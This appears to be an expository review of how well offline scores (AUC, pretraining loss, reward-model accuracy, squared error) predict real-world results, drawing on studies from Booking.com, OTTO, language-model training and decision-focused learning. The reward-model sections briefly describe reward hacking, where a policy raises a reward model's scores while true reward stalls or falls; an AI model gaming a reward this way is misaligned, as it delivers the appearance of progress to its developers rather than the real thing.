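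Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) compared the two approaches in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, using a field experiment with over 53,000 college students. The students received reminders to renew their financial aid applications before a non-binding deadline. In one year of the experiment, reminding everybody raised the share who applied early by 6.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 37%.

Athey and colleagues found that targeting students with an intermediate chance of applying worked best, and that sending reminders only to the students least likely to apply was detrimental. A likely explanation is that students who are almost certain to apply don't need a reminder, while many of those who are very unlikely to apply face an obstacle that a reminder can't remove. The researchers estimated that their preferred policy could get about 75% of the total benefit by reminding half of the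 students, compared with 50% for reminding a random half. Their preferred policy also used predictions of who would apply without a reminder, so accurate predictions were still useful, but not as a simple ranking from the highest need to the lowest.

### Better models that did not sell more

Companies with large websites can test whether a model's predictions lead to a benefit by randomly assigning visitors to different models. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019) reports what Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez learned from doing this at the travel site Booking.com. The company judged its models by business results such as the conversion rate, the share of visitors who make a booking.

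Each comparison tested a new model against one that had already shown a benefit in a trial. The researchers measured the relative change in both the offline score, computed on past data, and the business result. The offline score was AUC for classifiers and, for rankers, mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the position of the first correct item. Across 23 comparisons involving 46 models, the correlation between the two changes was −0.1 (90% confidence interval −0.45 to 0.27), so a larger offline gain did not reliably bring a larger business gain.

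The paper offers several explanations. The old model may already have captured nearly all the value available from a feature of the site, leaving little for a better model to gain, which is called saturation. The old and new models may also agree about most visitors, so that only a few see any change. Developers may have over-optimised a stand-in for the business result, for instance by attracting clicks that do not lead to bookings. Finally, some visitors react badly to uncomfortably accurate predictions, which the researchers compare to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at an almost human robot.

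Motohashi (2019) gives a numerical example of the agreement problem in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a Japanese slide presentation about the paper. Suppose the current model is right 80% of the time, and a new model corrects half of its errors but makes new errors in another 5% of cases. The new model is right 85% of the time, but the two models differ in only 15% of cases. If a trial includes everybody, the 85% of visitors whose experience does not change dilute the effect. Booking.com therefore compared results only among visitors for whom the models disagreed. If outcomes are equally variable in both groups, this reduces the number of visitors the trial needs by a factor of 1/0.15, or almost seven.

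Speed also matters, but neither loss nor AUC measures it. In one experiment, Booking.com deliberately slowed its site and found that a roughly 30% increase in response time lowered conversion by about 0.5%. A more accurate but slower model can therefore lose more bookings through delay than it gains through accuracy.

The correlation of −0.1 is weaker evidence than it may seem. With only 23 comparisons, the confidence interval is wide, and random measurement error in the gains pulls the correlation towards zero. If half the variation in each measured gain were noise, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.25, which is inside the interval. The comparisons also concern only further improvements to models that were already successful. A score can separate good models from bad ones even if it is useless for choosing between similar models, as with the image classifiers in *Accuracy on the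 Line*. Booking.com's machine-learning projects as a whole tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects.

Some of the company's largest improvements came from changing the prediction problem instead of the model. For example, to estimate how flexible travellers were about their dates, developers could predict how many other dates a person was considering or how likely they were to change dates. In another case, they stopped modelling preferences from clicks and analysed the text of guests' reviews instead. Such changes can make the old and new losses impossible to compare because the models predict different things.

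### Offline scores that did predict sales

An experiment at the German online retailer OTTO found a much closer relation between offline scores and live results. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) trained a recommendation model to predict both which product a shopper would click next and whether the shopper would order it. They designed the model so that they could change the balance between these two tasks after training, which let them use the same model to give each of five groups of shoppers a different version of the recommendations.

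They used two offline scores. Recall@20 is the share of products shoppers clicked next that the model had placed among its top 20 recommendations. Order density is the share of those correctly predicted clicks that led to an order. Over two weeks in 2024, each group saw about 5.3 million recommendations. The table shows how much each live result changed when an offline score rose by 1%:

| Offline score | Live result | Change | 95% confidence interval |
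|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Click-through rate | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Order density | Orders per click | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Recall@20 × order density | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Recall@20 | Orders per click | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |

These results show that an offline score can predict a live result, but only for a narrow range of models. All five versions came from the same model and differed only in the balance between clicks and orders. Recall rose as order density fell across these versions, so another score that changed steadily with the balance might have predicted the live results just as well. The experiment does not show that recall would predict which of two models with different designs performs better live. The confidence intervals may also be too narrow, because the analysis treats each recommendation as a separate observation, although one shopper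 can see many.

Two differences between the OTTO experiment and the Booking.com comparisons help explain their contrasting results. Recall@20 measures how well the model predicts clicks, so it is closely related to the click-through rate. Predicting flexible dates at Booking.com affects bookings much less directly, because the site must use the prediction to change what visitors see, and visitors must respond. The OTTO experiment also deliberately varied one system, whereas Booking.com pooled successive improvements to many products. A 1% gain in AUC for one product need not be worth as much as a 1% gain in mean reciprocal rank for another.

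Sample size matters too. At OTTO, the groups' rates of orders per click differed only in the fourth decimal place, and the interval for that result was wide even with millions of recommendations. If 3% of clicks lead to an order, two groups would each need about 890,000 clicks for a difference of 0.05 percentage points to reach 1.96 standard errors. A smaller retailer could find no relation between its offline scores and its sales only because it had too few customers.

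Even at OTTO, the best version depended on the goal. A 1% increase in recall led to about 0.9% more clicks but 0.2% fewer orders per click, so orders per recommendation rose by about 0.7%. A manager would therefore choose a version with higher recall to sell more products, but one with lower recall to increase orders per click.

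## Language models and reward models with equal scores

A hospital uses a risk model in the same form in which developers measured its loss. But developers usually measure a language model's loss after the first stage of training, then train it further before anybody uses it. Two language models with equal loss can therefore differ by the time people use them, because they respond differently to the later training.

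### Why developers steer by pretraining loss

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers fit the model to a large collection of text. The pretraining loss is the model's average cross-entropy on held-out text, so it depends on the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.61 nats is a perplexity of about 13.6, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 13.6 equally likely tokens.

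Pretraining loss needs no labelled tasks, and it falls predictably as models grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the usual formula for a model with p parameters and d tokens of training data:

loss = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to small models. Developers can therefore compare designs using small models and extrapolate to large ones. Scores on individual tasks are much less regular. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

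Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers, and often then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring outputs more likely. When users prompt the model, it may work through intermediate steps or use tools such as a search engine. None of this changes the pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

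Loss also averages over all tokens, although a few may decide whether an answer is right. Suppose a solution to a mathematics problem has 1,000 tokens, and the result depends on one plus or minus sign. One model gives the correct sign a probability of 0.6 and the wrong sign 0.4, while another model reverses these. Their average losses differ by only 0.0004 nats per token, but if both always output the most probable token, only the first solves the problem. Finding out how often real models with equal loss differ like this requires experiments.

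### The case that equal loss means equal ability

The best evidence that equal loss means equal ability comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which examines how a language model's loss on one data set relates to its loss on other data sets and on tasks. The pretraining data determined this relation. Model size, training settings and the tokenizer generally had little effect. Architecture also mattered little, even between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model. If two models learned from the same data and have the same loss, they should therefore have about the same loss on a new task.

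Language models trained on different data can have the same loss but differ in usefulness. Suppose one model has a loss of 1 nat on computer code and 3 nats on novels, and another has 2 nats on both. On a test set made up of equal parts code and novels, both have a loss of 2 nats, but a programmer would prefer the first. Training on the same data makes such differences less likely.

Lourie and colleagues call this relation the perplexity-capability correspondence. Their broader version says that, with the data fixed, models of the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even when nobody can predict what those capabilities are. They use it to justify comparing designs by loss alone. For example, they found that placing the normalisation layers (which keep the numbers inside a network on a stable scale) before the other layers works better as models grow. They assume the correspondence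 instead of testing it thoroughly, so their paper adds little independent evidence for it.

The correspondence between loss and usefulness matters more for larger models, because a larger share of them have nearly the same loss. Lourie and colleagues trained models with randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the lowest loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone developing a large model therefore has more near-equal candidates to choose from.

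As with the image classifiers, a score can predict ability well over a wide range and still be a poor way to choose between two models whose scores differ by 0.01 nats.

### Equal loss, different results after further training

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss. Their models learned to predict hidden tokens. The researchers then trained a simple linear classifier on each model's internal representations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. The classifier had to identify grammatical categories in the text:

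| Pretraining | Loss (nats) | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The adversarial model had an extra training objective designed to damage later performance without raising the loss. The look-up table has an excess loss of zero, so decisions based on its predictions would have no regret. But the table was the worst on both tasks, because they depend on a model's representations and it contains only the probabilities. The earlier bounds on regret do not apply when developers build something new from a model's internal workings.

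Nobody would deploy the adversarial model or the look-up table, but ordinary choices of model size and pretraining length also made a difference. At the same loss, larger models did better than smaller ones by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on three kinds of artificial text. Models also kept improving on the tasks when pretraining continued after the loss had levelled off.

Liu and colleagues explain these differences by flatness, meaning that small changes to a model's weights barely raise its loss. They measured the total curvature of the loss, which is lower for flatter models. On a third task, the standard model had a curvature of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarial model had 19.3 and 50.2%. They prove that, under certain conditions, random variation between training batches makes the weights drift towards flatter regions after the loss reaches its minimum. Their proof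 that the flattest model also does best on a later task covers only a toy language of matching brackets. On real text, models rarely get close enough to the lowest possible loss to test the explanation in the same way.

Han and colleagues ran tests on real text in which they varied weight decay, which pulls a model's weights slightly towards zero at every training step. After each ordinary update, the training procedure subtracts γλθ from each weight θ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With the usual default of λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0004, this removes 0.004% of each weight per step.

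In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026), the researchers compared five groups of models with up to 4 billion parameters. The models within a group had the same design, size and data, and differed only in weight decay. The researchers fine-tuned them on 12 tasks: six on reasoning, five on language understanding and common sense, and one on safety. The table shows which of the weight decays they tried gave the lowest pretraining loss and which gave the best results after fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks:

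| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the model with the lowest loss was not the best one after fine-tuning. Higher weight decay still helped when the researchers changed the learning rate and other settings. The researchers call a model's ability to learn from further training its plasticity.

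Lower loss tended to go with better results, but Han and colleagues had at most ten models per group and treat those correlations as only suggestive. They did not test reinforcement learning. For very large models, or models trained on far more text, they expect that a much lower loss may outweigh the benefit of plasticity.

It is less clear why weight decay helps. Models trained with higher weight decay overfitted their training data less, and a linear classifier could more easily identify a text's topic or sentiment from their representations. Either difference might make fine-tuning easier, but the experiment cannot separate their effects.

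*Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (Großer, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) found that models with very different losses can score about the same after fine-tuning. The study compared 27 models with 16 million parameters. One was trained on pooled data and had a perplexity of 89. The others were trained on data that stayed with many separate owners, and had perplexities between 216 and 384. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, all 27 scored between 50.0 and 53.1.

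This is weak evidence against judging models by loss, because five models with random weights and no pretraining scored between 50.9 and 52.6 after the same fine-tuning. Pretraining such small models hardly helped on these tasks, so better pretraining could not have helped much either. When the pretrained models were ranked by how well they predicted the text of the GLUE tasks without fine-tuning, the order closely matched the original one, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

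### Whether the findings conflict

The results for one group of Han and colleagues' models largely reconcile the two sides. These are three of the OLMo-2 models that learned from 140 tokens per parameter:

| Weight decay | Pretraining loss (nats) | Average accuracy on five benchmarks before fine-tuning | Place among the three after fine-tuning on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 61% | Third |
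| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% | First |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% | Second |

Accuracy falls as loss rises before fine-tuning, as the correspondence predicts, but after fine-tuning the model with the lowest loss does worst. The loss of the model with a weight decay of 0.3 is only 0.012 nats above the lowest, and that of the model with a weight decay of 1.0 is almost 0.1 nats above it.

The two findings are compatible because Mayilvahanan and colleagues relate losses to losses, which describe what a model can predict when pretraining ends, while Han and colleagues measure what it can do after fine-tuning. But Han and colleagues' results conflict with the broader claim that models of equal perplexity have equal capabilities, if "capabilities" includes what a model can do after fine-tuning. Different data cannot explain this conflict, because all the models in a group learned from the same data.

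To determine how far the correspondence extends, researchers could pretrain models of different sizes, architectures and weight decays on the same data, with several random seeds for each. They would then select models with nearly the same loss and test them after pretraining, after identical fine-tuning, and after identical reinforcement learning. The correspondence would hold at a given stage if models with different designs differed no more than models that differ only in seed. The researchers would also need to tune the later training separately for each model, since a learning rate that suits one may not suit another.

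Repeated pretraining would take most of the compute. Each of the OLMo-2 models in the table took two weeks on eight graphics processors, so ten seeds for two values of weight decay would occupy those processors for 40 weeks. Testing takes much less compute, and on the 5,000 mathematics problems that Han and colleagues used, an accuracy of about 50% has a standard error of only 0.7 percentage points.

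### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published pretraining losses for much larger models in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other methods of AI development only harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. Pachocki therefore proposes perplexity as a way to compare developers and set shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes the plan, companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

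In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analyse data on 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Pachocki connects particular losses with particular abilities. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. These observations cover only one company's models, and nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which loss. Researchers can use a model's loss to judge that it is stronger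 than its predecessors, but they can't predict from it what the model will be able to do.

In the same record, ability improved over a long period while loss hardly changed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. The blog attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between the two models and may not have corrected for this. The models presumably also learned from different data, so the example does not contradict the correspondence. But it shows how much developers can change a model's abilities after pretraining.

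In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tracked the ability of open-weight models, which anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, the index rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code or on other text. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result would hold for them, especially if a limit pushed developers to put more effort into later training.

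In 2026, loss began to fall much faster, but two capability indices, including Epoch's, stayed on their existing trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. For example, two models might predict text equally well, while only one gains much from writing a longer answer.

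The sudden fall may also be temporary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, we should not expect the loss to keep falling at the 2026 rate.

### What pairwise accuracy measures

Developers also compare reward models by a single score. A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a number that rates the output. To train one, developers collect pairs of outputs for the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. They then fit the reward model so that the preferred outputs tend to score higher.

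The usual test is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. If r is the reward model's score and r* is the true reward, a pair of outputs y and y′ counts as correct when:

sign(r(y) − r(y′)) = sign(r*(y) − r*(y′))

Like AUC, pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not on the distances between them. Order is enough for some uses, such as best-of-n sampling, where a language model produces n outputs and the user receives the one with the highest score. This is top-k selection with k = 1. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling.

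Order is not enough for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use the scores to change the language model itself. Researchers call the model in training a policy, written π. For each prompt x, training aims to maximise:

average r(x, y) − λ × KL(π, π₀)

The average is over the outputs y that the policy produces. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point π₀, and λ (here unrelated to weight decay) sets the penalty for moving.

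Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. One reward model scores the better answer 0.9 and the worse one 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, so both have 100% accuracy. Training adjusts the difference between the answers' logits, the numbers that the policy converts into probabilities. As that difference grows in favor of the better answer, the average reward rises at a rate of q(1 − q) times the gap between the scores, where q is the probability of the better answer. Since q starts at 0.5, the rate is initially 0.2 for the first reward model and 0.005 for the second. With small steps and no KL penalty, training the policy takes 40 times as long with the second.

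Multiplying the second model's scores by 40 would fix this case. But suppose it also gives a score of −1 to gibberish, which the policy almost never produces. Putting the two reward models on a common scale would then leave the second model's scores for the two likely answers close together.

### How low reward variance slows training

The quantity that matters is reward variance, the variance of the scores over the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove that a low variance makes training slow. If t is the time until the average reward rises by some chosen amount γ, then:

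t ≥ C × V^(−1/3)

V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, and C depends on γ, λ, the maximum output length and the network. The bound applies to both the reward model's scores and the true reward. When V is low, the training objective is nearly flat around the starting policy, so each step changes the policy very little. The proof also shows that training cannot speed up quickly.

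In the two-answer example, the variance is 0.16 for the first reward model and 0.0001 for the second, a ratio of 1,600. The theorem's minimum time therefore rises by a factor of about 12, while the actual time rises by a factor of 40.

Their second theorem compares two reward models on a prompt with N possible outputs. For any starting policy, there are reward models r and r′ such that:

- accuracy of r = 1, but t can be arbitrarily long
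- accuracy of r′ ≤ 2/N, but t ≤ C′/π₀(y⁺)

Here t is the time until the true reward rises by γ, y⁺ is an output whose true reward is more than γ above the starting average, π₀(y⁺) is its starting probability, and C′ depends on γ. Training can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model, yet quickly with an almost completely inaccurate one.

The accurate model r gives nearly the same score to every likely output. The inaccurate model r′ gives y⁺ a much higher score than everything else and ranks the other outputs wrongly. If y⁺ is the best of 100 outputs, r′ correctly orders only the 99 pairs that include y⁺, out of 4,950, so its accuracy is 2%. A policy trained with r′ still soon learns to produce y⁺.

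The second theorem assumes that training uses exact gradients and can adjust the probability of each output separately, neither of which holds for real language models. It also proves only that, at almost any level of accuracy, there are some reward models that train language models well and others that train them badly. Accuracy still matters because it makes reward hacking less likely, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the true reward stops improving or falls.

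### Experiments with reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A high-quality reward model stood in for human judgement and supplied the true reward. They trained five other reward models, using different mixtures of Pythia's own outputs and outputs from an existing data set. They also created a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale:

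| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's outputs | Accuracy on the data set's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the data set's outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. Since the researchers built it to have this fault, the result mainly confirms that the theory applies to a real language model. Less expectedly, for the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from the imperfect models levelled off sooner and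 could reverse through reward hacking.

After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy, and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's outputs. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed model, and all three figures come from very few reward models.

High variance was not enough either. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every language model. Training with it produced the largest increase in its own scores but not in the true reward, because it was too inaccurate. Which reward model worked best depended on the language model, as a third theorem predicts. Developers can therefore be misled if they rank reward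 models without considering the language model they will train.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a clearer benefit from accuracy. They trained ten reward models, reversing a different share of the human preferences in each one's training data. Each model in turn supplied the true reward, and the other nine served as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement the substitute achieved:

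(J(substitute) − J(start)) / (J(true) − J(start))

J is the average true reward of a language model's outputs, measured for a model trained on the substitute, a model not yet trained on either reward, and a model trained on the true reward. A result of 1 means the substitute worked as well as the true reward, and 0 means training on the substitute did not increase the average true reward.

Reward model accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. These correlations are moderate, although Wen and colleagues call the relation weak. For PPO, a linear fit on accuracy would still explain only about 41% of the variation, and policies trained on similarly accurate reward models often performed quite differently.

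Wen and colleagues may have found a more positive result for accuracy because of how they made their reward models. Training on reversed preferences makes a reward model less accurate, and probably also brings its scores closer together because the training data contradict each other. Accuracy and variance would then fall together, whereas Razin and colleagues deliberately separated them.

The choice of test data also affected how well accuracy predicted the results. Under best-of-n sampling, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, while accuracy on coding prompts had a correlation of only 0.24. Wen and colleagues recommend testing reward models on more outputs per prompt, which made accuracy a better predictor even when the total number of outputs stayed the same. A developer can also estimate reward variance before training, without human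 labels, by sampling several outputs per prompt from the language model and scoring them.

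## Training and choosing models by the quality of decisions

A developer who knows which decision a model will serve can train it on the quality of that decision instead of on prediction error. This is called decision-focused learning. It can greatly reduce regret when a model is too simple for the data, but it helps little when the model has the right form, and it can make the model less useful for other decisions. With either training method, developers still have to choose among several models with similar scores.

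### How decision-focused learning works

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, consider decisions whose cost is a sum of unknown quantities, such as the travel times of the roads along a route. Top-k selection has the same form, because the value of a selection is the sum of what each selected person contributes. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model predicts the unknown costs, ĉ, from facts available beforehand, such as the weather and the time of day.
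2. A solver, which is a program that finds the best decision for given costs, returns the decision w\*(ĉ) that would be cheapest if the predictions were right.
3. The developer calculates the regret of that decision under the true costs, c, which the training data record.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the regret.

In symbols:

regret = c · w\*(ĉ) − c · w\*(c)

This is the true cost of the chosen decision minus the true cost of the best one. Suppose a driver can take a valley road, which takes 10 minutes, or a hill road, which takes 12:

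| | Valley road | Hill road | Total squared error | Choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True time | 10 | 12 | | Valley | |
| Model L | 11.5 | 11 | 3.25 | Hill | 2 |
| Model M | 20 | 22 | 200 | Valley | 0 |

Model L's squared error is about a sixtieth of Model M's, but a driver who follows Model L takes the wrong road. Model M's error is the same 10 minutes on both roads, so it doesn't affect the choice.

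Elmachtoub and Grigas give a similar example with 20 data points, in which the costs of two roads follow curves and the model can draw only straight lines. The lines with the lowest squared error fit the curves closely but cross in the wrong place, so the driver switches roads at the wrong point. Lines trained to minimize regret fit the data poorly but lead to the right choice for all 20 points.

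### A substitute for regret

The fourth step fails when regret itself is the loss. Neural networks and many other models learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the loss. If Model L's prediction for the valley road falls from 11.5 to 11.4 minutes, the driver still takes the hill road and the regret is still 2. Regret changes only where the predictions for the two roads are equal, and there it jumps from 2 to 0. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the training algorithm can't use it to determine which way to move the predictions.

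Elmachtoub and Grigas replace regret with a surrogate loss, which they call SPO+:

SPO+ = max over w of {(c − 2ĉ) · w} + 2ĉ · w\*(c) − c · w\*(c)

SPO+ replaces regret with an upper bound that is easier to minimize. Regret uses only the decision with the lowest predicted cost, whereas SPO+ covers every possible decision and penalizes each one by twice its extra predicted cost. It measures that extra cost from the predicted cost of the truly best decision, instead of from the lowest predicted cost. SPO+ is convex, so training a linear model with it cannot get stuck at a false low point.

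For the two roads, the formula simplifies to:

SPO+ = max(0, 2 − 2 × predicted gap)

The predicted gap is the predicted time for the hill road minus the predicted time for the valley road. Model L has a gap of −0.5 and an SPO+ loss of 3, while Model M has a gap of 2 and a loss of 0. Unlike regret, SPO+ gives Model L a useful gradient, which lowers the valley prediction and raises the hill prediction. With a step size of 0.1, each prediction moves by 0.2 minutes per step. After two steps, the predictions are 11.1 minutes for the valley road and 11.4 for the hill road, so the driver correctly takes the valley road. Training continues until the gap is at least 1. This happens after four steps, when the predictions are 10.7 for the valley road and 11.8 for the hill road.

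When there are only two possible decisions and all mistakes are equally bad, SPO+ is the hinge loss of support vector machines. In *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, Liu and Grigas (2021) give conditions under which a low excess SPO+ loss guarantees low excess regret.

These guarantees need assumptions about how costs vary. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimizing SPO+ also minimizes expected regret if the costs vary symmetrically around their averages and some technical conditions hold. Travel times often don't vary this way. Suppose the valley road is 1 minute faster on 60% of mornings, but a jam makes it 10 minutes slower on the other 40%, and nothing in the data predicts the jams. The hill road is then 3.4 minutes faster on average. A model trained on squared error learns this difference and recommends the hill road. But the average SPO+ loss is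 lowest when the model predicts that the valley road is half a minute faster, so a driver who follows that prediction takes the road that is slower on average every day.

### Benchmark results

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary training with ten decision-focused methods on seven problems, with ten trials of each method. No method was best on every problem, though SPO+ was consistently among the more reliable.

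One problem was to find the fastest route across a grid with 40 road segments. The researchers trained linear models on 1,000 cases and tested them on 10,000. When the true costs were also linear, ordinary training had the lowest regret, SPO+ was slightly worse, and the other methods were considerably worse. When the true costs followed a polynomial of degree 8, which a linear model cannot represent, all but one of the decision-focused methods beat ordinary training.

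Decision-focused methods succeeded most clearly at finding routes across maps from a computer game, where a neural network predicted how hard each square was to cross. Every decision-focused method that the researchers could run did much better than ordinary training, whose regret grew as the maps became larger. But on a portfolio problem, four decision-focused methods did worse than ordinary training. On a problem of matching related articles, with only 27 separate networks of data, some decision-focused methods did better than ordinary training, but every method made poor decisions, with regret above 80% of the best achievable value.

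Decision-focused training can also be slow, because the solver has to run repeatedly. On a scheduling problem, SPO+ and three other methods took almost 100 times as long per pass through the data as ordinary training. Methods that stored earlier solutions and called the solver for only 5% of cases were much faster. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (Zheng, de Nijs and Lam, 2026) replaces the solver with a neural network that learns to produce good routes. On two difficult routing problems, this method made better decisions than ordinary training and trained faster than the other decision-focused methods tested.

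### Removing the errors that do not matter

*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) describes a training method that removes the part of the prediction error that cannot affect the decision. The driver must take exactly one road, so adding the same number of minutes to both predictions never changes the choice. Model L's errors are +1.5 and −1. Subtracting their average, 0.25, leaves +1.25 and −1.25. Training on this remainder moves the predictions towards 10.25 and 12.25, which have the correct gap. Model M's errors are +10 and +10, so nothing remains and training does not change the model.

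Lee and colleagues prove that when decisions change smoothly with the predictions, this remainder, rescaled to account for the curvature of the objective, is exactly the gradient of regret. The choice between two roads does not change smoothly, so during training they let the solver split the trip between the roads and add a small penalty for uneven splits. The gradient can still be too weak to learn from, so they add back some of the irrelevant error, at a tenth of the strength of the main signal.

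They tested linear models on the same kind of route problem and on a knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The table gives regret as a percentage of the best achievable total, averaged over five seeds:

| Problem | Degree of the true costs or values | Ordinary training | SPO+ | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | 2 | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
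| Routes | 8 | 15.4% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| Knapsack | 2 | 0.35% | 0.29% | 0.29% |
| Knapsack | 8 | 2.29% | 0.76% | 0.44% |

On routes at degree 8, both decision-focused methods had less than a third of the regret of ordinary training. Their regrets, 4.4% and 4.2%, differ by much less than the variation between seeds, but the new method is clearly better on the knapsack problem. On routes, the new method took 24 to 38 seconds to train, compared with 42 to 49 for SPO+ and 6 to 9 for ordinary training.

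The evidence from real share prices is weaker. Regret fell from 90.8% with ordinary training to 85.4% with the new method, but the new method's regret had a standard deviation of 6.9 points over only five seeds.

### When records show only one outcome

SPO+ and the method of Lee and colleagues need the true outcome of every option. Traffic records may contain the travel times of both roads, but a hospital sees how a patient fared with its programme or without it, but not both.

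Tan and Frazier (2024), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Black-Box Predict-then-Optimize*, show why squared error can be a poor guide in this situation. Older patients may have worse health whether or not they join the programme. A model with limited flexibility can lower its squared error by learning the effect of age and leaving out the smaller effect of the programme, even though only the programme's effect matters to the decision.

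Their alternative is to pair similar patients, one of whom joined the programme and one of whom did not. If their outcomes were y₁ and y₀, and the model predicted ŷ₁ and ŷ₀, the loss for the pair is:

|y₁ − y₀| / (1 + exp(k × s × (ŷ₁ − ŷ₀)))

Here, s is 1 if the patient in the programme did better and −1 otherwise, and k controls how sharply the loss changes. Suppose the patient in the programme has a health score of 0.8, the other patient scores 0.5, and k is 10. If the model predicts that the programme raises the score by 0.2, the loss is about 0.04. If it predicts a fall of 0.2, the loss is about 0.26.

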